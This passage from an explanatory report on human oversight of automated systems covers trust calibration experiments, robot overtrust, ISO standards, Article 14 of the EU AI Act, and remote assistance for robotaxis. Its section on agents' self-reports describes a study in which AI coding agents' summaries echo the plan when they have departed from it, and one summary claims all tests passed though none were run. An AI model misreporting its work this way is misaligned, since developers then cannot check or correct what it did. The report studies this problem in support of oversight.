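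Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because the participants never learned which predictions were right. A warehouse technician usually finds out by the end of the shift whether a robot's route was blocked, so she can learn more from experience than the participants could.

### Practising with failures and repairing trust

Seeing a machine fail can affect operators more than a description of its failures. In 2008, Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automatic aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the aid make rare errors during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who did not. The experiment was small, and people who see a wrong diagnosis in training may well stop checking after a year without another.

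Seeing a machine fail can also make people trust it too little. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automatic detector. People who saw the detector make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. But the explanation restored people's trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

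Trust repair, which means restoring trust after a failure, can lead people to rely on a machine that is still faulty. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner studied its timing in 2015 with 319 people in a virtual office building. A robot guided them badly and later asked them to follow it out of an emergency. An apology, a promise to do better or a new reason to trust the robot could each win people back if it came with the new request, but not if it came immediately after the mistake. An operator's safety, though, depends mainly on whether somebody has fixed the fault. If the robot still takes wrong turnings, a good apology makes it more dangerous, because people will follow it.

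Corrections have the opposite drawback, since they can draw attention to mistakes the user had missed. In Ding and colleagues' test, the human trust estimate rose after five of nine corrections and fell after three. A user who learns that the chatbot was wrong has good reason to trust it less, so the falls were not necessarily failed repairs.

### The robot that everybody followed

Robinette and other colleagues then staged the evacuation in a real building, in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, competently for half of them and with an obvious mistake for the other half. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although they could have left by the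 door they came in through.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it make a mistake a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected the mistake to affect whether people followed it, as it had in their tests in virtual buildings. They then tested robots that performed worse with a few more people. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not leave the way they had come in.

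Relying on the robot was clearly inappropriate in the dark-room version, but the main result is harder to interpret. A robot that has trouble finding a meeting room may still be able to find the exits, particularly if its makers built it for emergencies. The participants also knew they were in an experiment and may have assumed the university would not put them in real danger. In that case, they trusted the experimenters more than the robot. A real fire might have made them more careful or left them even less time to think.

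The experiment is still a problem for every remedy that relies on people noticing failures. The participants had recently seen the robot fail and had an obvious alternative, but they still followed the robot. With smoke in the corridor and an alarm ringing, they needed an instruction, and only the robot was giving one. Marked exits and a trained member of staff would probably protect them better than a display of the robot's confidence. The robot's makers could also program it to stop giving directions after it has lost its way.

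### Reports that software agents write about themselves

A supervisor of a software agent often has little to observe. A developer who gives a coding task to an AI agent typically comes back later and reads a summary the agent wrote. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with automatic logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The logs recorded 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

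On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model reconstruct, from the summaries alone, which types of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A human developer might do better, but they didn't test one.

A summary has to leave things out, and the typical one made four claims about a session of 59 actions, so a low percentage is not in itself a fault. When the agent had followed its plan, the summary matched the log. More worryingly, the further the agent had departed from the plan, the more closely the summary resembled the plan instead. A developer who remembers the plan will therefore find the summary reassuring even when the agent has not followed it.

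About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as that all tests had passed. In one session with that claim, the log showed that the agent had searched the test files but never run a test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking every claimed outcome that no logged action verified. This would calibrate developers' trust better than a longer summary, because it would show them which claims to check. Their evidence comes entirely from coding, where logs are detailed and most results are easy to test, so other kinds of agent may be harder to check.

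### Is trust the wrong target?

All these remedies assume that supervisors should aim for calibrated trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied this aim far beyond the problems it suits. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog, with a storm coming. A software tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right that the path was shorter, and the hiker trusted it, but the decision turned out badly.

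Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Decisions come in layers. A person chooses a path, but also chooses how to choose it, for example by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating the choice. Trusting an AI system is a form of delegation, and so only one strategy among several.
2. Calibration compares trust with trustworthiness, which requires a way to tell whether the machine's answers are correct, a standard that stays the same, and a fixed set of goals and options.
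3. These conditions hold in "small-world" problems, where somebody can list the possible situations and their consequences. They fail in "large-world" problems, where some of these are unknown and nobody can find them out.
4. People now use AI for many large-world problems, including medical, legal and personal decisions.
5. The difficult part of such a problem is working out what the goals and options are, and counting how often people accept correct recommendations doesn't measure that.

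Benk and Sokol conclude that designers should help people and AI systems work out together what is uncertain, including whether to delegate at all.

The first premise is sound, and someone who can wait for the fog to clear may not need the tool. The second is right about measurement, since the radar example works only if somebody knows what each echo was. The hiker example is weaker than it seems. Trust in Lee and See's sense concerns the person's own goals, and the hiker presumably wanted to get home unhurt. A tool that measures distance excellently but has no information about shelter deserves little trust for that purpose. On this reading, the hiker's trust lacked functional specificity, which is a failure of calibration in the ordinary sense.

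Benk and Sokol could answer that the hiker hadn't weighed safety against speed until the storm broke, so there was no settled goal for the tool to serve. This supports their view better than the injury does. They also consider the reply that calibration only needs better mathematics. Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024), for instance, compare people's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker who knows what each outcome is worth. Benk and Sokol object that this works only after somebody has settled what the problem is. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They also accept that many people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however sensible the reasoning behind it.

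Much of an operator's work is well defined. Whether a robot is about to hit a ladder has a correct answer, a tester can stage the event, and the technician's goal does not change while she reaches for the button. Calibrated trust therefore remains a sensible target for her. Her employer's decision to run the robots at night with one technician on duty is closer to a large-world problem, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong in the building. Even if the technician's trust in the robots is well calibrated, the employer can't infer from it whether one person is enough.

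## What standards and technical reports specify

Several standards and laws cover human oversight, but they differ greatly in how binding they are, and the standards that deal with oversight most directly are still drafts. An employer may look to these documents to decide, for example, whether one technician is enough for the night shift.

### What each kind of document can require

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, whereas a law binds everyone within its scope, and courts and regulators can enforce it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard after its members, the national standards bodies, have voted for it. Most standards contain requirements, which use "shall", and recommendations, which use "should". A company that claims to conform must meet every requirement that applies to it but can depart from the recommendations.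 Some standards contain hardly any requirements. SAE's J3016, for example, defines levels of driving automation but doesn't set requirements for how well a car drives.

A technical specification can also contain requirements. ISO publishes one when a technology is still changing or when its members cannot yet agree on a full standard. For example, ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, set limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of a person's body. ISO moved this material into its main standard for industrial robots in 2025. A technical report contains only information, so nobody can conform to or violate it.

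A harmonised standard is voluntary, but following it has legal effect in the European Union. The European Commission requests the standard from European standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC, and cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company that follows the standard has met the legal requirements it covers, unless somebody shows otherwise. A company may choose another method, but then it has to prove that the method satisfies the law. Many companies will prefer to follow the standard, which gives it a lot of influence even though it is voluntary.

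### The scope of ISO/TR 9241-810

ISO/TR 9241-810 is a technical report on the ergonomics of robotic, intelligent and autonomous (RIA) systems. ISO published it in 2020, and CEN adopted it unchanged in 2022. ISO's catalogue lists only the 51-page first edition. ISO sells the full text for 204 Swiss francs, and the free sample ends early in clause 6. The public sources for the later clauses are mainly the contents list and the slides *Evolution of Human Factors standards* by Jonathan Earthy, who chaired the ISO subcommittee that prepared the report.

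The scope is much wider than oversight. It includes machines that people physically encounter, such as robots and driverless cars, and buildings that collect data about their occupants or adjust the surroundings. Some of the software agents it includes work with a user through an interface, while others act without any input, for example by choosing adverts. It also covers the combined effect of several systems on the same person, and effects on society and government. Somebody who walks through a building that detects moods may not know the system exists, and so has no chance to oversee it.

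### Why a tool is no longer the model

The ISO 9241 series has so far treated a computer as a tool. CEN's edition of the technical report argues that robotic, intelligent and autonomous (RIA) systems need a different model because they are more connected, more social and less predictable. A carpenter can learn exactly what a plane does because it works the same way every day, but a robot that learns from experience may respond differently to a situation it has met before. According to the report, interaction with such an agent "can become a relationship", with a personality as the interface.

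They illustrate the difference with a shared task, first between people and then between a person and a machine. People who work together have to notice when they have misunderstood each other, predict what others nearby will do, and have something safe to fall back on if cooperation breaks down. If a hospital porter and a linen robot meet at a narrow doorway, for example, each may wait for the other to go first. This problem doesn't arise with hand tools such as a plane or a hammer.

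The argument is strongest on prediction. An overseer who cannot predict a machine from its controls alone needs other evidence of what it will do next, and coactive design rests on the same reasoning. The talk of relationships is riskier, because a robot with a pleasant personality may win more trust without performing any better, and it can't answer for its mistakes as a colleague can. The stop button should also behave exactly like a tool.

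The alternatives to tool use in Earthy's slides include teamwork, replacing a person's job, controlling something from a distance, influencing people's behaviour, and a "parasitic" arrangement in which the person serves as a source of data. This variety suits the scope better than teamwork alone, since a building that detects moods is hard to describe as a teammate. Earthy also pointed out that none of the models described how organisations or whole societies relate to these systems.

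### Issues without answers

The technical report sorts human-system issues into six categories. In his slides, Earthy suggested what safety would involve in each category and where the corresponding requirements might belong.

| Category | What safety involves | Where a requirement might belong |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of a system on a person | Effects on individuals to prevent | Regulation, including health and safety at work |
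| Interaction between a person and a system | Situations to prevent, acceptable delay, authority to decide or override | A performance standard, possibly mandatory |
| Effects of several interacting systems on people | Transparency, ability to override | Regulation, business practice, engineering standards or contracts |
| Organisational issues | Processes, governance, effects on stakeholders, learning behaviour | Industry codes and standards of practice, possibly mandatory |
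| Social, cultural and ethical issues | Fairness, trust, offence, safeguarding, privacy | Regulation or convention, possibly religious rulings, probably civil liability |
| Issues that emerge across society | Loss of control, accountability | International conventions and regulations |

The interaction category matters most to an operator. It includes acceptable delay, which could become a measurable requirement, such as that a remote stop command take effect within half a second. Trust is listed further down, with fairness and privacy. That placement makes sense for the public's trust in a technology, but an officer's trust in a collision-avoidance program depends on its displays and performance, so a standard for those displays would have to address trust too.

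Clause 8 lists the hazards of neglecting ergonomics. Earthy's version includes bad experiences for users and other affected people, negative social effects, dysfunctional workplaces, unrealized benefits and rejection of the system. It also includes "compromised safety through error, delay and violations". For example, if a robot stops too often, a technician may tape over its sensor, a violation that better design could have prevented. These hazards are plausible, but most apply to any badly designed machine. The list has no estimates of how often they occur, so it helps a designer ask questions more than set priorities.

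Clause 10 and Annex D cover the changes that other ergonomics standards need. The headings in the annex include workload, measurement of a person's state, industrial robot safety, principles of dialogue, the management of emergent behaviour and "Who is the user?" The heading on function allocation that changes during operation also ends in a question mark. Earthy concluded that human-centred design must take account of people who are affected without being users, such as a visitor who has to walk around the linen robot. He also wanted the design process to become more dynamic for agents that learn. Conventional practice has a serious gap here, because testing a robot at one point does not cover what it learns afterwards.

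ISO/TR 9241-810 sets no requirements. Its stated focus is "breadth not depth, and issues not answers", and it leaves solutions to future standards. It is intended for decision-makers, designers, engineers, ergonomists and people who develop standards, though the list of changes is mainly for the last group. A manufacturer can use the categories as a checklist of questions, but a claim of conformity with the report would be meaningless.

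ISO is working on a follow-up, ISO/CD 9241-812, titled *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Its committee-draft ballot closed on 31 August 2025. The draft builds on good practice in supervisory control and on the topics of the technical report, and according to its abstract it will provide "practical ergonomics guidelines". Its scope repeats five of the six items in the technical report and omits the effects on society and government. The omission is probably sensible, since interface designers can do very little about the loss of control across a society.

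### Standards with firmer content

ISO 9241-210 specifies a process for human-centred design. Designers study the users, their tasks and their surroundings, specify what the users need, produce a design, and evaluate it against those needs, repeating steps until the design meets them. ISO closed a review of the 2019 edition in December 2024. For the night shift, an employer following the process would watch technicians at work and test the proposed job with some of them before fixing the staffing. The process does not set a minimum number of technicians, and a careful team could follow every step and still misjudge how people behave after a year without a failure.

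ISO 11064 applies similar thinking to control centres. Under its first part, designers divide functions between people and machines, define the resulting tasks and design the jobs before they lay out the room. Other parts cover the layout of rooms and workstations, displays and controls, the environment and evaluation. This order helps correct the leftover rule, because designers must consider the whole job before they buy the screens. Annex D of the technical report uses the series as an example when discussing organisational changes. Operators in a plant control room usually supervise a stable process, but those supervising a fleet of learning robots may have a different process after every software update.

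The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, on industrial robots, is much more concrete. For example, when somebody teaches a robot by hand at reduced speed, its tool may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The person holds a three-position switch, and the robot stops if they release it or squeeze it hard in a panic. ISO 10218 has also long required that nobody can start the robot from elsewhere while one person controls it from a handheld panel. The standard covers machines such as factory arms, not the hospital's linen robot, but the same rule would stop a porter from pressing "continue" while a technician was reversing that robot with a joystick.

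ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the controllability of automated AI systems. ISO and IEC define a controllable system as one that allows "a human or another external agent" to intervene in its functioning. A second computer could therefore provide the control, as Volvo's emergency brakes might have done in Tempe. The specification addresses whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes between them, what resources the transfer takes, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify and validate these abilities. This is close to what a handover needs, but the specification applies to every kind of AI system, so it cannot set how many seconds a particular driver should have.

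Guidance on oversight itself is less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. It had become a draft international standard by November 2025, and the German standards institute, DIN, took comments until 16 February 2026. The word "guidance" in the title suggests recommendations, so a company will probably be unable to use it to prove that its overseers are effective. A separate project, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, is to include requirements for organisations that use AI systems but is at a much earlier stage.

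### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Oversight measures can be part of the system, or the provider can identify measures for the deployer to carry out. In either case, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

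- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The Article also has a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

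These abilities cover most of what an overseer needs to prevent harm, including an understanding of the system and the authority and means to stop it. The list does not mention how much time the overseer needs to intervene, or whether the overseer would make a better decision than the machine, although a lawyer could argue that the word "effectively" covers both. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's introductory text, adds that the people assigned to oversight should have the necessary competence, training and authority. It also calls, where appropriate, for operating limits that the system cannot override by itself and that do not depend on anyone's attention.

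The AI Act refers to automation bias, a term from psychology that is unusual in law. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, although the bias arises at the deployer's workplace. For example, a provider of recruitment software can include a clear warning, but it doesn't decide how long a recruiter has to review each application.

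No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I. Lawmakers cited the late supporting standards as one reason for the delay. They also softened a general duty on training, so providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

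Human oversight requirements for robots will mostly come through the EU's machinery regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which already contained motor vehicles and marine equipment. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the changes, only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to such machines. The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into the machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a warehouse robot may therefore have much the same duty under a different law.

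### The European standard for oversight

CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency together. The *Human oversight guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, still refers to a draft standard with all three subjects in its title. CEN and CENELEC have since split the subjects into separate parts, and the draft of the first part, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

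DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the third part, prEN 18229-3, which covers human oversight. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 for public enquiry until 7 October. The European bodies still have to address the comments and approve a final text. That text can create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it. The draft already has an annex relating its clauses to the AI Act, which a harmonised standard needs.

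The draft's clause headings describe an operator's job more closely than the Act's wording does. One heading, "Reaction timeframe", addresses the missing element of time, and another is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Others cover overload and conflict, and the regular review of oversight assignments. The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving to a safe state.

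The heading on infeasibility is especially welcome. If a machine can injure someone in half a second, the standard should direct its maker to protections that work without human intervention. A weak version of the clause might only require the maker to record that nobody could intervene in time, and the overseer's role would then be nominal.

### Could an auditor tell?

Suppose a company uses software to recommend which job applicants to reject, and its recruiters make the final decisions. An auditor wants to know whether the provider has enabled the recruiters to "remain aware" of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. The problem extends beyond Europe, since the paper lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South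 Africa among the countries whose rules also call for human involvement in decisions made with AI, though in vaguer terms than the AI Act.

The auditor could start by checking that the manual describes automation bias and that the screen displays a reminder. This would take ten minutes, but recruiters may have stopped noticing the reminder after a week. A quiz would show whether they know what automation bias is, though someone can define it correctly and still accept every recommendation.

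To find out how recruiters behave, the auditor would need an experiment. Suppose the auditor prepares 400 applications from clearly qualified people. Recruiters judge 200 of them unaided and wrongly reject 40, or 20%. They judge the other 200, which are equally difficult, after the software has wrongly recommended rejection, and reject 90, or 45%. The unaided group is necessary because recruiters make some mistakes without any software. The wrong recommendations appear to have added 25 percentage points to the error rate.

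If the judgements are independent, the 95% range for the increase runs from about 16 to 34 points. With only 50 applications in each group and the same percentages, it would run from 7 to 43, which is too wide to be much use. The recruiters must also not know which applications are part of the test, or they will be unusually careful.

Even the larger experiment doesn't settle whether the provider complied. The recruiters may understand automation bias but have too little time to resist it, in which case their employer is more to blame than the provider. Article 14 also sets no limit on how much influence a wrong recommendation may have. Twenty-five points looks bad, but an auditor who failed the provider would have to choose the limit, and another auditor might choose a different one.

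An auditor can tell whether the provider supplied a warning, and can measure overreliance at some expense, but can't derive a clear pass or fail from the wording of the law. The speed limit for teaching a robot by hand is much easier to audit because ISO 10218 specifies both what to measure and the highest acceptable value. The draft European standard has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". If the final version prescribes a method and a pass mark, auditors will be able to reach consistent decisions. If it requires only that the provider run some test and file the result, auditors will be able to confirm only that a result was filed.

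The table compares the documents as they stood in early October 2026. For the drafts, it shows the planned subjects, which may change.

| Document | Status | Roles | Trust | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TR 9241-810 | Technical report, 2020, no requirements | Raises the question of who the user is | An issue to consider | Ability to override is an issue to consider |
| ISO/CD 9241-812 | Committee draft, ballot closed August 2025 | Guidance for ergonomists and interface designers | Builds on topics in the technical report | Draws on supervisory control practice |
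| ISO 9241-210 | Standard, 2019 | Design based on users and their tasks | Indirect, through evaluation with users | Indirect, through users' needs |
| ISO 11064 | Series of standards | Division of functions and design of jobs | Indirect, through displays | Layout of controls and workstations |
| ISO 10218 | Standard, 2025 | Protection of people who work with or near a robot | No test of attitudes | Stops, hold-to-run switches and a single point of control |
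| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification, 2024 | A person or another agent as controller | Indirect, through observing the system's state | Transfer of control and its cost |
| ISO/IEC DIS 42105 | Draft standard, November 2025 | Guidance for human oversight | Open until publication | Open until publication |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Duties for providers, abilities for overseers | Awareness of automation bias | Disregard, override, reverse or stop |
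| prEN 18229-3 | European draft, August 2026 | Assignment and review of overseers | Awareness of automation bias and tests for it | Reaction time, override, reversal and safe state |

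## Supervising driverless road vehicles

The safety driver in Tempe was supposed to watch the road from inside the car. Robotaxis have no employee on board to do this, and the people who supervise them work in control rooms, sometimes on another continent. For years, the companies published little about this work. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about these workers to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, and his office published the letters in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

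### How a robotaxi asks for help

A Waymo car normally starts the exchange itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the process, and the company's letter to Markey adds some details:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes. It may ask for help even when its software could proceed with confidence.
2. The request goes to a free agent with a certificate for that type of request. The types range from checking whether a passenger has left a mess to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
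3. The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the software has detected, and can rewind the pictures.
4. The agent answers the question, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
5. Meanwhile the car goes on making its own decisions. If the doubt clears up, it carries on without the answer, which according to Waymo happens with the vast majority of requests.
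6. When an answer arrives, the software compares it with the current surroundings and uses it, delays it or rejects it.
7. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car. If the first car is still stuck, somebody drives out to fetch it.

In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a path, but the car waits to follow it because a cyclist is about to cross. The car is designed to check human advice in this way.

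The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. If an exchange with an agent abroad takes ten seconds, transmission both ways takes about half a second, and the agent spends most of the rest looking and thinking.

Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, so if a car fails to recognise an emergency, it won't send a request that alerts them. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) presents a shooting in Austin, Texas, as a case where this mattered. Agents also play no part in avoiding collisions. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the car braked by itself from 17 mph. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving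 System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

### Tesla's last resort

Tesla's remote staff answer requests from the car or its passengers, and they can change its path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot it and lock its doors. If nothing else works, they may drive it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only if the car is travelling at 2 mph or less and grants access, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. The letter also describes checks on the connection and the car's condition before the car accepts any command.

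This is remote driving under SAE's definition, and the other six companies told Markey that they don't do it. Waymo comes closest, with a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it off a fast road. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The difference in speed matters because a remote driver sees delayed video. If the video takes 150 milliseconds to arrive, the command takes as long to return, and the operator needs one second to react, the car travels almost 6 metres at 10 mph before it begins to brake, compared with just over 1 metre at 2 mph. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual distances.

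Tesla argues that the capability lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to arrive. This argument is reasonable, and it became stronger in September 2026, when Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab. The car has no steering wheel, so a police officer who finds one on a level crossing can't get in and steer it away. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) reports that, the day after the rides began, federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the Cybercab meets safety rules.

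### What the companies disclosed

The letters, and the follow-up answers in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), allow a rough comparison.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way delay | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | 7¾-hour shifts, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
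| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for three years | Not given | About 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad | Typically 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

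Markey objects most strongly to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. His office argues that their local licences are no substitute for a test on American traffic rules. The objection has some force for legal questions, such as whether a car may pass a bus, but little for identifying an object such as an empty bag. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on the road rules of the places where its cars operate, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States.

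Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's staff take frequent breaks. The laboratory evidence on fading attention comes mostly from people who watched continuously, so it applies less directly to Aurora's specialists, who respond to requests. Their problem is more likely to be ordinary tiredness at the end of a night, which Aurora addresses with a fatigue programme and by letting staff take time off.

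None of the companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. May Mobility said such figures are confidential and could be misleading because every company counts differently. Waymo argued that the raw number is not material because its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, but that share could fall even if the total number of interactions rose.

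Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Futurism reports that its safety chief had declined to give such numbers at a hearing two weeks earlier. The newsletter Understanding AI, in a passage reposted by Human Progress, called 70 surprisingly small. One agent for every 43 cars is a small number, but requests for help aren't necessarily rare. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet drives about 4 million miles, or 340 miles for each agent-hour. If an answer takes 30 seconds and agents are busy 70% of the time, each can give 84 answers an hour, or one for every 4 miles driven. If an answer takes two minutes, they can give one for every 16 miles. These are maximum rates, and the true rate may be far lower, particularly as the 70 include the emergency team, so the staffing figure is compatible with cars needing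 help on most trips or hardly ever.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the most informative case, in which nobody was hurt.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of the bus. The weather was clear and it was daylight. The road had two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no physical divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

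An empty Waymo car approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places the car behind the bus, but the NTSB's account, which is based on video, has it oncoming.) Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

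The car was right to hesitate, but the agent's answer overrode that hesitation. In most accounts of oversight, a person instead catches a machine's mistake. The first of the five premises on which human intervention depends held, because the car itself alerted the agent. The agent also had enough time, because the car was standing still. But the agent misunderstood the scene, which made the intervention worse than none.

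Neither the agent's licence nor a slow connection, both of which Markey's office asked about, is likely to explain the error. The agent was in Michigan, so probably had a US licence, and moving every agent to the United States would not have prevented it. A delay of 150 milliseconds hardly matters when a bus is standing at the roadside with its stop arms out.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could be an answer to either. An agent who couldn't make out the signals might also have chosen "No" if the screen offered no better option. The wording also doesn't show what the car will do with the answer. An agent asked "May the car pass this bus?" would know that a careless "yes" could endanger a child, but one asked to classify a picture may not think about the car at all. The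 traffic could also have misled the agent, because four drivers had just behaved as though the signals were off. These explanations are conjecture, because the NTSB has not reported what the agent saw or thought. Whatever the cause, a better prompt would cover one fact at a time, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and state what the car will do with each answer.

It is harder to explain why the car accepted the answer. All seven companies told Markey that their software rejects dangerous advice, and his office regards this case as evidence against that claim. The claim is more plausible when the advice is a path, which the car can reject if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, than when it answers a question the car asked because it was unsure. There may also have been nothing in front of the car to hit. The law requires drivers to wait because a child may be about to step out, and a check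 for collisions doesn't protect that child.

The car could still have kept its own doubts in the calculation. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are on at 90%, and agents misread such scenes 2% of the time, in either direction. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still about 16%:

0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

No sensible rule would let a car pass a school bus at those odds. If the software had started with an estimate of 50%, the same answer would leave only a 2% chance. So a car should require more evidence before it accepts an answer that contradicts its own estimate, especially one that lets it start moving again. A second agent who also answered "No" would reduce the 16% to less than half a percent, provided that the two made mistakes independently, which they would not if sunlight on the camera misled them both. The car could also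 wait for the bus to drive off, which usually takes less than a minute or two.

### The federal inquiries

The Austin case was one of a series. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. Waymo finished updating its software by 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 cars in December.

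The violations continued. The Austin school district counted 19 in the 2025 school year. In a complaint that Government Technology quotes, the district described a car that passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. The agent wrongly answered "No" eight weeks after the update was complete.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. NHTSA explains in its summary that it opened the query because most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date. The query is also meant to find their causes. Waymo responded that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

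A lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because the police can act on a violation only if somebody records it, and schools are closed for part of that period. The causes of the incidents matter more than their number because they determine the remedy. The recall update was supposed to keep the car stationary at a bus. In the January case the car stopped, then moved off, relying on a human agent's answer. If several of the later incidents followed the same pattern, better bus detection alone would not prevent them, and the remedy would have to include changes to the agents' screens, their training and the rule for accepting their answers. The NTSB has so far issued only a preliminary account, which does not give a probable cause.

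### Who is responsible in law

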